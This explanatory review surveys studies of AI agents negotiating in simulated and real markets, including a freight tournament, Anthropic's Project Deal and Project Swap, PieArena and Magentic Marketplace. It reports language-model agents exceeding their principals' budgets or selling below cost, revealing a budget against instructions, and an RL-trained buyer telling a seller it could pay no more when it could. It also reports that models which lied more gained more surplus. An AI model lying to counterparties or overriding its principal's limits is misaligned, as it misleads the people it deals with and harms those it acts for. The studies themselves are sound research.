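In the supply-chain league, where agents run factories, the best designs paid little attention to their opponents. Both 2024 winners used simple rules to avoid buying too much or too little. One checked every combination of the offers it had received, and the other followed a textbook method of stock control. In 2025, the simpler track's 2024 winner still had the highest score, 1.0915, just ahead of three new agents that shared first place. Prices in that track stay within a narrow range and the penalties for missing a target quantity are significant, so an agent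 gains more from ordering the right amount than from haggling.

### Nine kinds of negotiator in a freight market

In November 2026, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues reported a tournament in which several types of program competed for the same business. They work for Freight Technologies, which develops negotiation software for freight brokers, and disclose this as a potential conflict of interest.

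The market consists of shippers, who need goods moved, and carriers, who move them. Nine programs each played both roles. In the balanced version, every shipper bargained with every carrier at the same time, in 81 negotiations of up to 12 turns. Offers could move only towards the other side. A program forfeited the negotiation if it backtracked or made an offer outside the permitted range.

A standard matching procedure then gave each shipper at most one carrier. Shippers preferred the lowest agreed price and carriers the highest, so a carrier could agree on a price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival. A carrier's score was the price minus the average price for the route, and a shipper's score was its profit after paying for the goods and the freight. Anyone left without a partner scored zero.

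The researchers ran 400 rounds of the balanced market and 432 of each unbalanced one. To unbalance a market, they removed two programs from one side, rotating through all 36 possible pairs. For each program acting as a carrier, the table gives the share of rounds in which it found a partner and its average margin.

| Program | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
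| Imitator with learned acceptance | 79%, $99 | 84%, $112 | 62%, $65 |
| Reinforcement learner trained without rivals | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| Optimiser that tracks the opponent's offers | 80%, $84 | 91%, $114 | 69%, $64 |
| Basic optimiser | 79%, $80 | 87%, $79 | 76%, $75 |
| Search over sampled opponent limits | 69%, $71 | 82%, $115 | 23%, $31 |
| Basic imitator | 89%, $46 | 94%, $61 | 86%, $60 |
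| Reinforcement learner trained against rivals | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
| Fixed rule that also values continuing | 92%, −$22 | 93%, $0 | 89%, −$40 |
| Fixed rule | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

The first four programs were statistically tied in the balanced market. The optimisers weigh price against the chance of acceptance, as in the $85 example above. The better optimiser predicts the opponent's next offer by fitting a straight line to all the previous ones. Both imitators learned to copy the better optimiser's offers, and the more successful imitator also learned separately when to accept.

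The fixed rule nearly always found a partner but lost money doing so. The minimum price it will accept falls with the square of the time remaining, so by the halfway point it has dropped three-quarters of the way to its floor. The researchers describe this minimum as falling slowly at first, but under their published formula it falls fastest at the start. This early drop probably accounts for much of the loss.

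The first reinforcement learner had trained against one opponent at a time and was rewarded for closing at a good price. Its training had not included rival carriers that could undercut it. When shippers were scarce, it found a partner in only 16 per cent of rounds but earned about $255 on each job it won. Its average margin was still well above the fixed rule's.

The second learner, which the researchers trained against rivals, found partners reliably but made generous offers. As a shipper it opened at about 94 per cent of the most it could pay, and carriers accepted at once. It earned $788 per round in the balanced market, while the other eight programs earned between $1,039 and $1,125. The researchers blame a flaw in its training, which gave it no information about how its other negotiations were going, but they have not yet retrained it to check. Its rewards may also have contributed,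 since it lost 0.5 points for an impasse but none for a deal at the worst permitted price.

The ranking among carriers did not hold among shippers. Among shippers in the balanced market, the fixed rule came second, and the opponent-tracking optimiser and its more successful imitator came seventh and eighth. Apart from the second reinforcement learner, however, no shipper did significantly better or worse than any other. When carriers were scarce, no shippers differed significantly. The prices were synthetic, and the researchers did not tune each program's settings, so the order could change in a real freight market.

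### Language models against the freight programs

The researchers then put nine open-weight language models into a smaller version of the market. Each model played 40 rounds in each role, alongside three rivals on its own side: the fixed rule, the opponent-tracking optimiser and the more successful imitator. The instructions gave the model its exact price limits and the negotiation history, and it replied with a structured move instead of free conversation.

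| Participant | As carrier: found a partner, average margin | As shipper: found a partner, average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator with learned acceptance | 100%, $69 | 99%, $1,118 |
| Opponent-tracking optimiser | 100%, $64 | 100%, $1,149 |
| Fixed rule | 100%, −$61 | 100%, $1,163 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38%, −$18 | 50%, $3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80%, −$64 | 97%, $463 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 90%, −$65 | 95%, $380 |
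| Llama 3.1 8B | 100%, −$113 | 100%, $549 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100%, −$136 | 60%, $407 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 97%, −$88 | 100%, $585 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82%, $25 | 97%, $1,264 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100%, −$21 | 100%, $909 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 3%, $0 | 3%, $4 |

The models lost significantly to the optimiser and the imitator in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. As carriers, the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) nearly always found a partner, but they got worse prices than even the fixed rule did.

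Four models beat the fixed rule as carriers, but two of them did so mainly by failing to trade, which left them with zero profit instead of a loss. The largest DeepSeek model rarely answered within the 90-second limit because it did not fit into the memory of the researchers' graphics card. Llama 3.3 70B earned the highest average profit of any shipper, but its lead was not statistically significant after 40 rounds.

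Some failures were unrelated to bargaining. DeepSeek-R1 7B forfeited one negotiation because it tried three times in a row to accept an offer while also stating an amount, which the rules did not allow.

These results leave open how frontier models would do. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the researchers tried only one set of instructions. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues found GPT-5 at least equal to trained business students. They also gave models extra software to structure their reasoning, which helped weaker models a great deal and frontier models much less. This suggests that the strongest models already did most of this reasoning unaided. The finding may not carry over to the freight market, where only the numbers counted, because *PieArena* used cases from a negotiation course, in which a model can argue and ask questions. A current frontier agent could also write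 and run its own optimiser, which the freight test did not allow for.

### How language models open and concede

If two negotiators keep making concessions of equal size, the price ends up midway between their opening offers. Splitting the difference seems fair, but it therefore rewards whoever opens further from the middle. Suppose a seller asks $70 for a bottle of cologne. A buyer who opens at $50 and meets the seller halfway pays $60, while one who opens at $10 and does the same pays $40.

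One of the negotiations in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* was over a cologne. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The buyer, an untrained Qwen3-30B model, opened at $50, and the seller asked for $60. The buyer's second offer was its whole budget of $56, which would have given the seller the entire $32.76 surplus.

Opening offers do not fully determine the final deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* measured how closely they predicted the final terms of contracts for a quantity and a payment. When the seller opened, the correlation was 0.16 for quantity and 0.38 for payment, where 1 is a perfect match. Both were higher when the buyer opened. Sellers tended to open with an average quantity, about 60 units, whatever kind of buyer they faced. Openings that vary so little cannot predict much, so the low correlation for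 quantity does not prove that they had no influence.

The buyer's budget can also affect how hard a model bargains. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. Budgets ranged from 80 per cent of the wholesale cost to 120 per cent of the retail price.

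Buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, although their instructions were to get the lowest price possible. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Part of that gap exists because a buyer who cannot afford the retail price can only complete a deal at a discount.

Some buyers paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget early in the conversation and the buyer revealed it, against its instructions. The seller then based its price on that figure. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this mistake, but the other four models made it to some extent. Weaker buyers sometimes kept pushing for a discount until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had stated its lowest price.

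### Deals that break the principal's limits

Zhu and colleagues instructed buyers to reject any price above their budget and sellers to reject any price below their cost. Two of the five budgets in the study were no higher than the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no price could satisfy both sides, so the only correct outcome was no deal.

| Model | As buyer: exceeded the budget | As seller: sold below cost |
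|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

No buyer exceeded its budget when it could afford the retail price, so the rates at tighter budgets were higher than these averages. At the lowest budget, Qwen2.5 7B sold below cost in nearly 18.5 per cent of cases. The weakest models broke their limits most often, but OpenAI's o3, the best negotiator in the study, exceeded its budget more often than GPT-4o-mini did.

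The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to read each conversation and decide whether the buyer had accepted and at what price, so some recorded violations may be misreadings. A marketplace could prevent most real violations by checking each price against the principal's limit before confirming the deal, as the freight tournament did. This check would not stop an agent from overpaying within its budget.

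### Training a model to bargain

The researchers in the cologne experiment then trained the same Qwen3-30B model by reinforcement learning. It played the buyer, and an untrained copy played the seller. For each completed deal, the buyer received the reward

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, P the price and C the seller's cost. If the budget exceeds the cost, R is the buyer's share of the surplus. A buyer with a $56 budget who pays $30 for the cologne gains $26 of the available $32.76, a reward of 0.79. If the cost exceeds the budget, any deal brings a negative reward. Walking away scored 0, and offering more than the budget ended the negotiation with a score of −1. The reward contained nothing about manners or style.

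The buyer trained on 802 Amazon products for 60 rounds of 512 negotiations each, and its behaviour changed in four phases.

1. In the first 12 rounds, it learned to open much lower, and its reward rose.
2. Up to about round 20, its openings were so low that sellers often refused to deal. The share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell to its lowest point.
3. Up to about round 30, it raised its openings slightly and reached more deals.
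4. From then on, it lowered its openings again, but about 90 per cent of negotiations still ended in a deal. Conversations also grew longer.

The researchers attribute the last phase to better persuasion, but the buyer may also have learned how long this seller would hold out. To separate the two explanations, they would need to keep the same sequence of offers and remove the arguments.

After training, the buyer opened at $10 for the cologne, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and bought it at that price. It told the seller it could go no higher, although it had another $26 to spend.

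On 128 products that it had not seen in training, the trained buyer did much better than far larger models.

| Buyer | Average reward | Deals reached | Share of surplus in completed deals | Offers above budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 92% | 84% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 44% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 91% | 37% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.32 | 92% | 33% | 0% |
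| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73% | 24% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.01 | 75% | 16% | 15.6% |

GPT-5.4 reached as many deals as the trained buyer and never exceeded its budget, so its weakness was the price it agreed to. Llama 3.3 70B, the best language model in the freight market, earned nothing on average here, partly because it offered more than its budget in nearly 16 per cent of negotiations, each of which scored −1. In the freight market, the worst penalty for an offer outside the permitted range was forfeiting the negotiation.

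The trained buyer had an advantage over the other buyers in this test because it had trained against the same seller model. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, its average reward fell to 0.41, but a GPT-5.4 buyer earned only 0.18. The trained buyer reached a deal in 75 per cent of these negotiations. The paper gives 0.41 as both its average reward and its share of the surplus in completed deals, which is hard to reconcile with that deal rate. If 0.41 is the share in completed deals, the trained buyer's average reward would be about 0.31, still well above the GPT-5.4 buyer's.

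The researchers also told the seller to beg for a better price. The trained buyer earned 0.70 and GPT-5.4 earned 0.38. GPT-5.4 had earned 0.40 from an ordinary seller, so the begging made little difference to it, although the researchers think that general-purpose models give way out of "artificial empathy". The trained buyer reached deals with the begging seller 77 per cent of the time, against 89 per cent for GPT-5.4. Vaccaro and colleagues found that cold agents in the MIT competition lost more from failed deals than they gained from better terms. Here, the trained buyer's better prices more than made up for the deals it lost.

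## Whether the model or its instructions decide who gains

Every agent in the MIT competition ran on the same model, but some averaged $10 in the chair case and others averaged $49 because their instructions differed. In the cologne experiment, the researchers changed the model instead, and a buyer that had gained almost nothing then took most of the surplus. Both results matter to someone deciding whether to pay for a stronger model or work on an agent's instructions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run two markets among its employees that bear on this choice. Several research groups have also had models from different companies bargain with each other.

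### A week of trading in an Anthropic office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on a market for used goods that the company ran in its San Francisco office for a week in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees volunteered. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend, and the employee afterwards received a gift card for $100 plus the agent's earnings, minus its spending.

Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic turned the answers into the agent's instructions. One participant asked for hard bargaining and low opening offers. Another wanted to seem nice, not like a haggler. A third asked the agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did.

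The agents traded in a channel on the company's Slack. A program gave them turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Participants could not step in once trading began. The goods were real, unlike those in most experiments of this kind, and people met at the end to hand over what their agents had sold, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

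Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions.

| Run | Model behind each agent | Participants could watch | Goods changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claude Opus 4.5 for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | No | No |
| D | Claude Opus 4.5 for everyone | No | No |

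Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's frontier model at the time and Haiku 4.5 its smallest. In runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting either. This random assignment is an advantage over the MIT competition, where the people who wrote warm agents may also have been better at writing instructions. Participants learned which run was real, and how the runs differed, only after completing a survey about the results.

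In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

### What the stronger model was worth

Participants completed 2.07 more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Anthropic compared each person's results under both models, so differences between participants' belongings or instructions cannot explain the gap. The effect is large, since the average participant took part in only 5.4 deals in the real run.

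Some of the extra deals probably came at the expense of other agents, because all the agents in a market competed for the same goods and buyers. If Opus simply added two deals per person, an all-Opus market should have had about 35 more deals than one in which half the agents ran on Haiku. The four runs produced 782 deals. The real run, in which every agent ran on Opus, produced 186 of them, and the other three averaged 199. One run is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that a market made up of stronger agents produces more deals.

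For prices, Anthropic fitted a regression to all 782 deals:

price = item effect + run effect + $2.68 × (seller used Opus) − $2.45 × (buyer used Opus) + error

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The item effect accounts for price differences between items, so the two dollar figures come from comparing sales of the same item in different runs. The estimates imply the following prices relative to a sale between two Haiku agents.

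| | Buyer used Haiku | Buyer used Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Seller used Haiku | $0 | −$2.45 |
| Seller used Opus | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

When both sides had the same model, the price hardly depended on which model it was. The gap between the best and worst pairing for a seller was $5.13. The mean price of $20.05 is probably a better comparison than the $12 median Anthropic cites, because the regression averages over expensive items as well as cheap ones. A stronger agent gained a seller about 13 per cent of the mean price and saved a buyer about 12 per cent.

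Simple averages exaggerate the effect of the buyer's model. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. In the regression, the buyer's model accounts for only $2.45 of that difference. The rest probably arose because the two groups of deals involved different items.

In Anthropic's best-known example, the same person sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and for $65 when Opus did. In a published exchange between two Opus agents, the seller's agent suggested about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference. The $27 gap between the Haiku and Opus sales is ten times the average effect of an Opus seller, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its typical size.

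Opus may have got more partly by asking for more. It asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competition among several buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. So $20 of the $30 difference was already in the asking prices. If this was common, a seller with a weaker agent could have recovered part of the loss by telling it what price to ask. Anthropic does not report how much of the average gap came from opening prices.

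Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose which deals to make. Anthropic acknowledges that if Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, some of the price difference reflects their search rather than their bargaining. This may not matter much to the people they represented. In a narrower comparison of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus's advantage as a seller was $3.64. An item was also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell through an Opus agent, but that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

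The experiment compared two models made and sold by the same company, which therefore has a commercial interest in the finding that a better model gets better deals.

### Did participants notice a weaker agent?

After the trading, the participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four runs, but were not told which run was real or which model had represented them. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but chance could easily explain the difference.

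Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage, and warns that the losing side in real markets might not realise it is worse off. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. With only 28 people, the split would have had to reach 20 to 8 to be statistically significant on a standard test. If about 60 per cent of people preferred Opus, the test would usually have missed it.

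The survey questions may also not have measured what the stronger model provided. An average fairness rating near 4 can mean that most deals seemed fair, or that ratings of deals that favored opposite sides averaged out. A person ranking whole sets of purchases may care more about getting the right book or board game than about paying $2.45 less for it, so someone who preferred the Haiku result did not necessarily overlook a loss.

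The participants were generally pleased with the service, and 46 per cent said they would pay for something like it. They were colleagues who had volunteered and received $100, so paying customers might be harder to please.

### Aggressive instructions

To measure the effect of instructions, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. The table shows the results alongside those for the model. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

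| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (p = 0.057) | 5.2 points (p = 0.43) |
| Price received by the seller | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) | +$0.95, allowing for asking prices (p = 0.275) |
| Price paid by the buyer | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) |

Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant.

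Whether that adjustment is right depends on why the asking prices were higher. If aggressive participants happened to own better things, Anthropic had to remove the difference to make a fair comparison. But an asking price is also part of an agent's instructions. If participants told their agents to start high as a bargaining strategy, the adjustment removes one of the main ways the instructions could have worked. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because each participant's instructions stayed the same in all four runs.

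The test of instructions was much less precise than the test of models. Anthropic could compare sales of the same item by Opus and Haiku, but it had to compare aggressive participants with other people. The published estimate and p-value for buyers imply a plausible range for the effect of aggressive instructions, from a saving of roughly $3.30 per item to an extra cost of about $4.50. Aggressive instructions could have saved buyers more than Opus did, and the experiment might not have detected it.

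Anthropic writes that model quality mattered much more than instructions in this experiment. A more cautious reading is that the experiment found an effect of the model but did not establish whether the instructions had one. Anthropic notes some tension with *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025), which found that people's demographic characteristics and the way they wrote their prompts affected how well their agents did.

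The agents did follow instructions about style, as the cowboy showed. Perhaps they also bargained harder when told to, but gained nothing because the other side could trade with someone else. Or two Claude agents may have stayed friendly and cooperative even when one had orders to be tough. Anthropic says it did not set up the market to be especially competitive.

### Models from different companies

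Outside Anthropic's experiments, the fullest comparison of models bargaining against each other is *PieArena*, in which Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and kept 13. To qualify, a model had to walk away when no acceptable deal existed and complete a job negotiation without breaking its limits. The main contest used three cases. One was about the price of a service, and the other two, a job offer and a licence, covered several issues. Each pair of models negotiated each case 12 times, with each model playing each role six times, and each negotiation lasted up to six rounds of messages.

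The researchers ranked the models by estimating a skill score for each. The expected share of the surplus for the first party is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = own skill − opponent's skill + speaking-order effect + role effect

If the other effects are zero and the two skills are equal, each side's expected share is half. A skill lead of 0.4 raises the more skilled side's expected share to 60 per cent. The role effect accounts for cases that favour one side.

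OpenAI's GPT-5 clearly led in the price case, but the leading models were too close to separate in the cases with several issues. The ranking mostly reflects the terms of completed deals, because the share of the surplus is undefined when two agents fail to agree. GPT-5 also reached agreement in 96 per cent of its negotiations, near the top of the 79 to 97 per cent range across all 13 models.

The researchers also matched GPT-5 with business students at the end of a negotiation course. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60 per cent of the surplus on average, but it was always the buyer, so some of its advantage may have come from the role. In 40 negotiations over a job offer, with the roles balanced, the students took 54 per cent and GPT-5 took 46, a difference that chance could explain. The students had been coached on this kind of case immediately beforehand.

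Why some models did better is less clear. One possible reason is skill at calculating the value of a deal, which GPT-5 got right 99.6 per cent of the time and the older GPT-4.1 only 5.4 per cent. But xAI's Grok 3 finished in the middle of the ranking despite getting it right only 15 per cent of the time.

Models that lied more tended to get better terms. A separate AI judge, which the researchers checked against human ratings, read the transcripts without knowing which model had written them. It recorded a lie rate of about 11 per cent for Grok 4 and 40 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A model whose lie rate was one standard deviation higher than its opponent's took about 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus. The judge also rated how well each model had behaved, and a model that beat its opponent on this rating by a similar margin took 1.8 points less. This fits the MIT finding that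 warm agents got slightly worse terms in the deals they completed. Both associations are small, and Grok 4 got competitive results while lying relatively rarely.

Other comparisons suggest that the gain from a stronger model varies with the goods. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, covers the earlier study in which models bought and sold electronics, vehicles and property. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more than they would have with equally capable agents on both sides. Haiku buyers in Project Deal paid roughly 12 per cent more. One likely reason is that both sides in the earlier study knew the retail price, which limits how far either agent can move the price, while an item such as a broken bicycle has no list price.

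A newer model does not always bargain better, either. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had four OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller, and compared the results with those of people who had bargained over the same case. The models tended to fix on prices at the extremes of the possible range whatever the circumstances, and better models did not negotiate more effectively.

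That result conflicts with Project Deal less than it seems to. Each model in the house negotiations played 100 times against a copy of itself, so the test could not have detected one model's advantage over another, such as Opus had over Haiku. All four were also small models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano), so their abilities varied little. But bargaining ability is different from general ability, since the small model that researchers trained to buy cologne did far better than much larger ones.

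Another comparison of leading models may soon be available. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that in December Yale University announced an analysis of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. Yale said the analysis explains which model does best and why, but the announcement did not name the models or the winner.

### Giving every model the same help

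*PieArena* also tested the effect of giving a model more support. Zhu and colleagues ran each model twice, once with only the facts of the case and once with two additional components. The first tracked what the other side seemed to want, and the second set goals and tactics for each round. The components resemble the preparation that NegoMate's instructions required in the MIT competition, but they continued to operate throughout the negotiation.

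In one test, each model negotiated a job offer with a copy of itself. The table shows, for some of the models, what share of the largest possible surplus the two copies created. Pairs of business students averaged 0.874.

| Model | Without added components | With added components | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | +0.010 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 | +0.017 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | +0.108 |
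| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 | 0.934 | +0.092 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.814 | 0.891 | +0.077 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 | +0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | +0.103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | +0.106 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models was 0.206 without the added components and 0.110 with them, so the choice of model mattered less when the experimenter supplied them. Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger of the two models in Project Deal, created less value than the students without the components and about as much with them.

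These figures measure the total surplus, not who took it, but the contest between different models showed a similar pattern. In the cases with several issues, the added components moved Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 from twelfth place to seventh and Grok 3 Mini from eleventh to eighth. GPT-5's lead in the price case shrank. A user with a weaker model could make up some of the disadvantage by adding these components, at least until opponents did the same.

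The components made some models worse at part of the task. In the cases with several issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculations were right 80 per cent of the time without the components and 57 per cent with them. The researchers suspect that the additional text overloaded the model. Instructions that help one model can therefore harm another, so NegoMate's victory with GPT-4o-mini may not carry over to other models.

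### Why the MIT competition and Project Deal differ

The MIT competition found that instructions mattered, while Project Deal found that the model mattered and that aggressive instructions did not detectably help. These findings are compatible, because all the MIT agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and the competition could not have detected an effect of the model. Project Deal did vary the instructions, but only as much as 69 colleagues' requests in short interviews varied, and most of those colleagues wanted to stay on good terms with each other.

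Instructions varied much more at MIT than at Anthropic. The agents at MIT included a ruthless one called The Art of the Deal and one called Loser, which was meant to fail. None of the instructions Anthropic quotes from its interviews are nearly as extreme, and an employee who asked for low opening offers still wanted a deal.

A failed negotiation also mattered less in Project Deal than in the competition. The warm agents in the competition gained mainly by avoiding impasses, because they had only one chance to trade with each opponent. An agent in Project Deal that drove away one buyer could try another, which might explain why aggressive sellers were about as likely to sell their goods as other sellers.

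Even if instructions had the same effect in both experiments, Project Deal might not have detected it. Vaccaro and colleagues could measure a difference of about $3 per negotiation between warmer and colder agents in the chair case because each agent played hundreds of times. Project Deal's estimates of the effect of aggressive instructions were uncertain by several dollars in either direction, in a market where the typical item sold for $12.

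### What an experiment that varied both would show

To compare the effects of the model and its instructions directly, an experimenter would run every set of instructions on every model, with the same cases and opponents. In this invented example, two models each use three sets of instructions and obtain these shares of the surplus.

| | Reckless instructions | Ordinary instructions | Expert instructions |
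|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20% | 40% | 52% |
| Stronger model | 40% | 55% | 58% |

Whether the model or its instructions matter more depends on which models and which instructions are compared. When the comparison includes only ordinary and expert instructions, the stronger model adds 10.5 points on average and the expert instructions add 7.5. When reckless instructions replace the ordinary ones, the stronger model adds 13 points and the expert instructions add 25.

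The full table also shows how the model and the instructions combine, which neither researcher would see from averages. Expert instructions are worth 12 points more than ordinary ones to someone with the weaker model, but only 3 points more to someone with the stronger one. A person with the weaker model and expert instructions does nearly as well as one with the stronger model and ordinary instructions, so the weaker model with expert instructions may be the cheaper choice.

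The instructions from the MIT competition would suit such an experiment because hundreds of people put effort into writing them, and they range from excellent to deliberately terrible. Running all 197 finalists on two models would create 394 agents. A complete round-robin would take 394 × 393 = 154,842 negotiations per case, four times as many as the original final. The experimenter could avoid most of these negotiations by having every agent play the same small panel of opponents.

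*PieArena* partly follows this design, because it ran each model with and without the same added components. But the researchers tested only one kind of added help, which they wrote themselves, so the results cannot show how much ordinary users' instructions differ in quality.

### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) is the closest to such an experiment in a market. The company published it in September as a more controlled successor to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. After chatting for about five minutes about what they liked to read, each sent a Claude agent to a trading floor to pitch the book, haggle with other people's agents and come back with something the person would enjoy. Everyone supplied one item of the same kind, which made the comparison simpler.

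Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, which solves two of Project Deal's problems. The people and books stay the same when the instructions change, so the experimenter no longer has to compare aggressive people with friendly ones. The many repetitions also reduce the influence of luck.

The model again affected an agent's negotiating results more than its instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's, because Anthropic changed both the model and the instructions in the same markets. However, the result applies to the instructions Anthropic chose and may not hold for a set as varied as the MIT entrants wrote. An agent also has little to gain or lose by being ruthless when colleagues are swapping free books.

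Project Swap also measured how well an agent knew what its principal wanted, which the earlier experiments had mostly taken for granted. In Project Deal, one participant's agent guessed his taste well but made a poor purchase, a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

To test this knowledge, Anthropic had each participant rank ten books and compared the ranking with the agent's. The agent and the person preferred the same book in 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but on this measure the agent would still choose the wrong book in nearly four out of ten comparisons. Some mistakes would matter little because the person likes both books almost equally, while others could leave someone with a book they never read.

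According to Anthropic, the agents traded well with the information they had, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. A stronger model or better bargaining instructions can help an agent get the book it bargains for, but that may be the wrong book if the agent has misjudged the reader's taste.

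## How much of the possible gain agent markets achieve

In Project Swap, Anthropic had to ask people which books they preferred before it could judge how well their agents had done. In a fully simulated market, the experimenter makes up every participant's preferences and can therefore calculate the largest possible gain. If the best possible trades would produce gains of $1,000 and the agents' deals produce $800, the market has achieved 80 per cent of the possible gain.

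That percentage does not show who received the $800. A new rule can raise the total gain and leave one side with almost nothing, or move money from buyers to sellers without changing the total. Some studies use scores that combine the total with how it is divided, so a lower score does not always mean that the total fell.

### How Magentic Marketplace works

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft Research released as open-source software in October 2025. Each customer and each business has its own agent. The agents deal with each other through a central server, and a purchase takes five steps.

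1. The customer's agent receives a request in plain language, for example for a restaurant that serves a crispy flautas plate and has outdoor seating and live music.
2. The agent searches the marketplace, which returns the names and descriptions of businesses.
3. It chooses which businesses to contact and asks about their menus, prices and amenities.
4. The business agents reply and send proposals that list items and prices.
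5. The customer's agent pays for a proposal, which completes the sale.

Business agents can't look for customers, so they depend on the customer agents to find them.

The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller one had 33 customers and 99 businesses. The researchers generated all the data, with one set for Mexican restaurants and one for home contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open-weight models. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

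The customer's gain from a purchase is

gain = V × F − P

where V is what the customer would get from having the whole request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity and 0 if anything is missing. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $24 on average, V is $48. A suitable restaurant that charges $20 gives the customer a gain of $28, while one that charges $20 but has no outdoor seating leaves the customer $20 worse off.

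Bansal and colleagues add up these gains and call the result consumer welfare. This measure is narrower than the usual one because it leaves out what the businesses earn. If a customer pays $24 instead of $20 for the same meal, the restaurant gains the $4 that the customer loses. If a customer buys an unsuitable meal, they get nothing of value, and the restaurant's gain cannot make up for the missed $48. Both mistakes lower consumer welfare, but only the unsuitable purchase reduces the total gain to customers and businesses.

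### Good search, poor search and too many results

For comparison, the researchers calculated what customers would gain under four simple rules for choosing among businesses with the right items on the menu. The rules were to pick a business at random, to pick the cheapest regardless of amenities, to pick at random among those with the right amenities, and to pick the cheapest of those with the right amenities. The last rule gives the best possible result.

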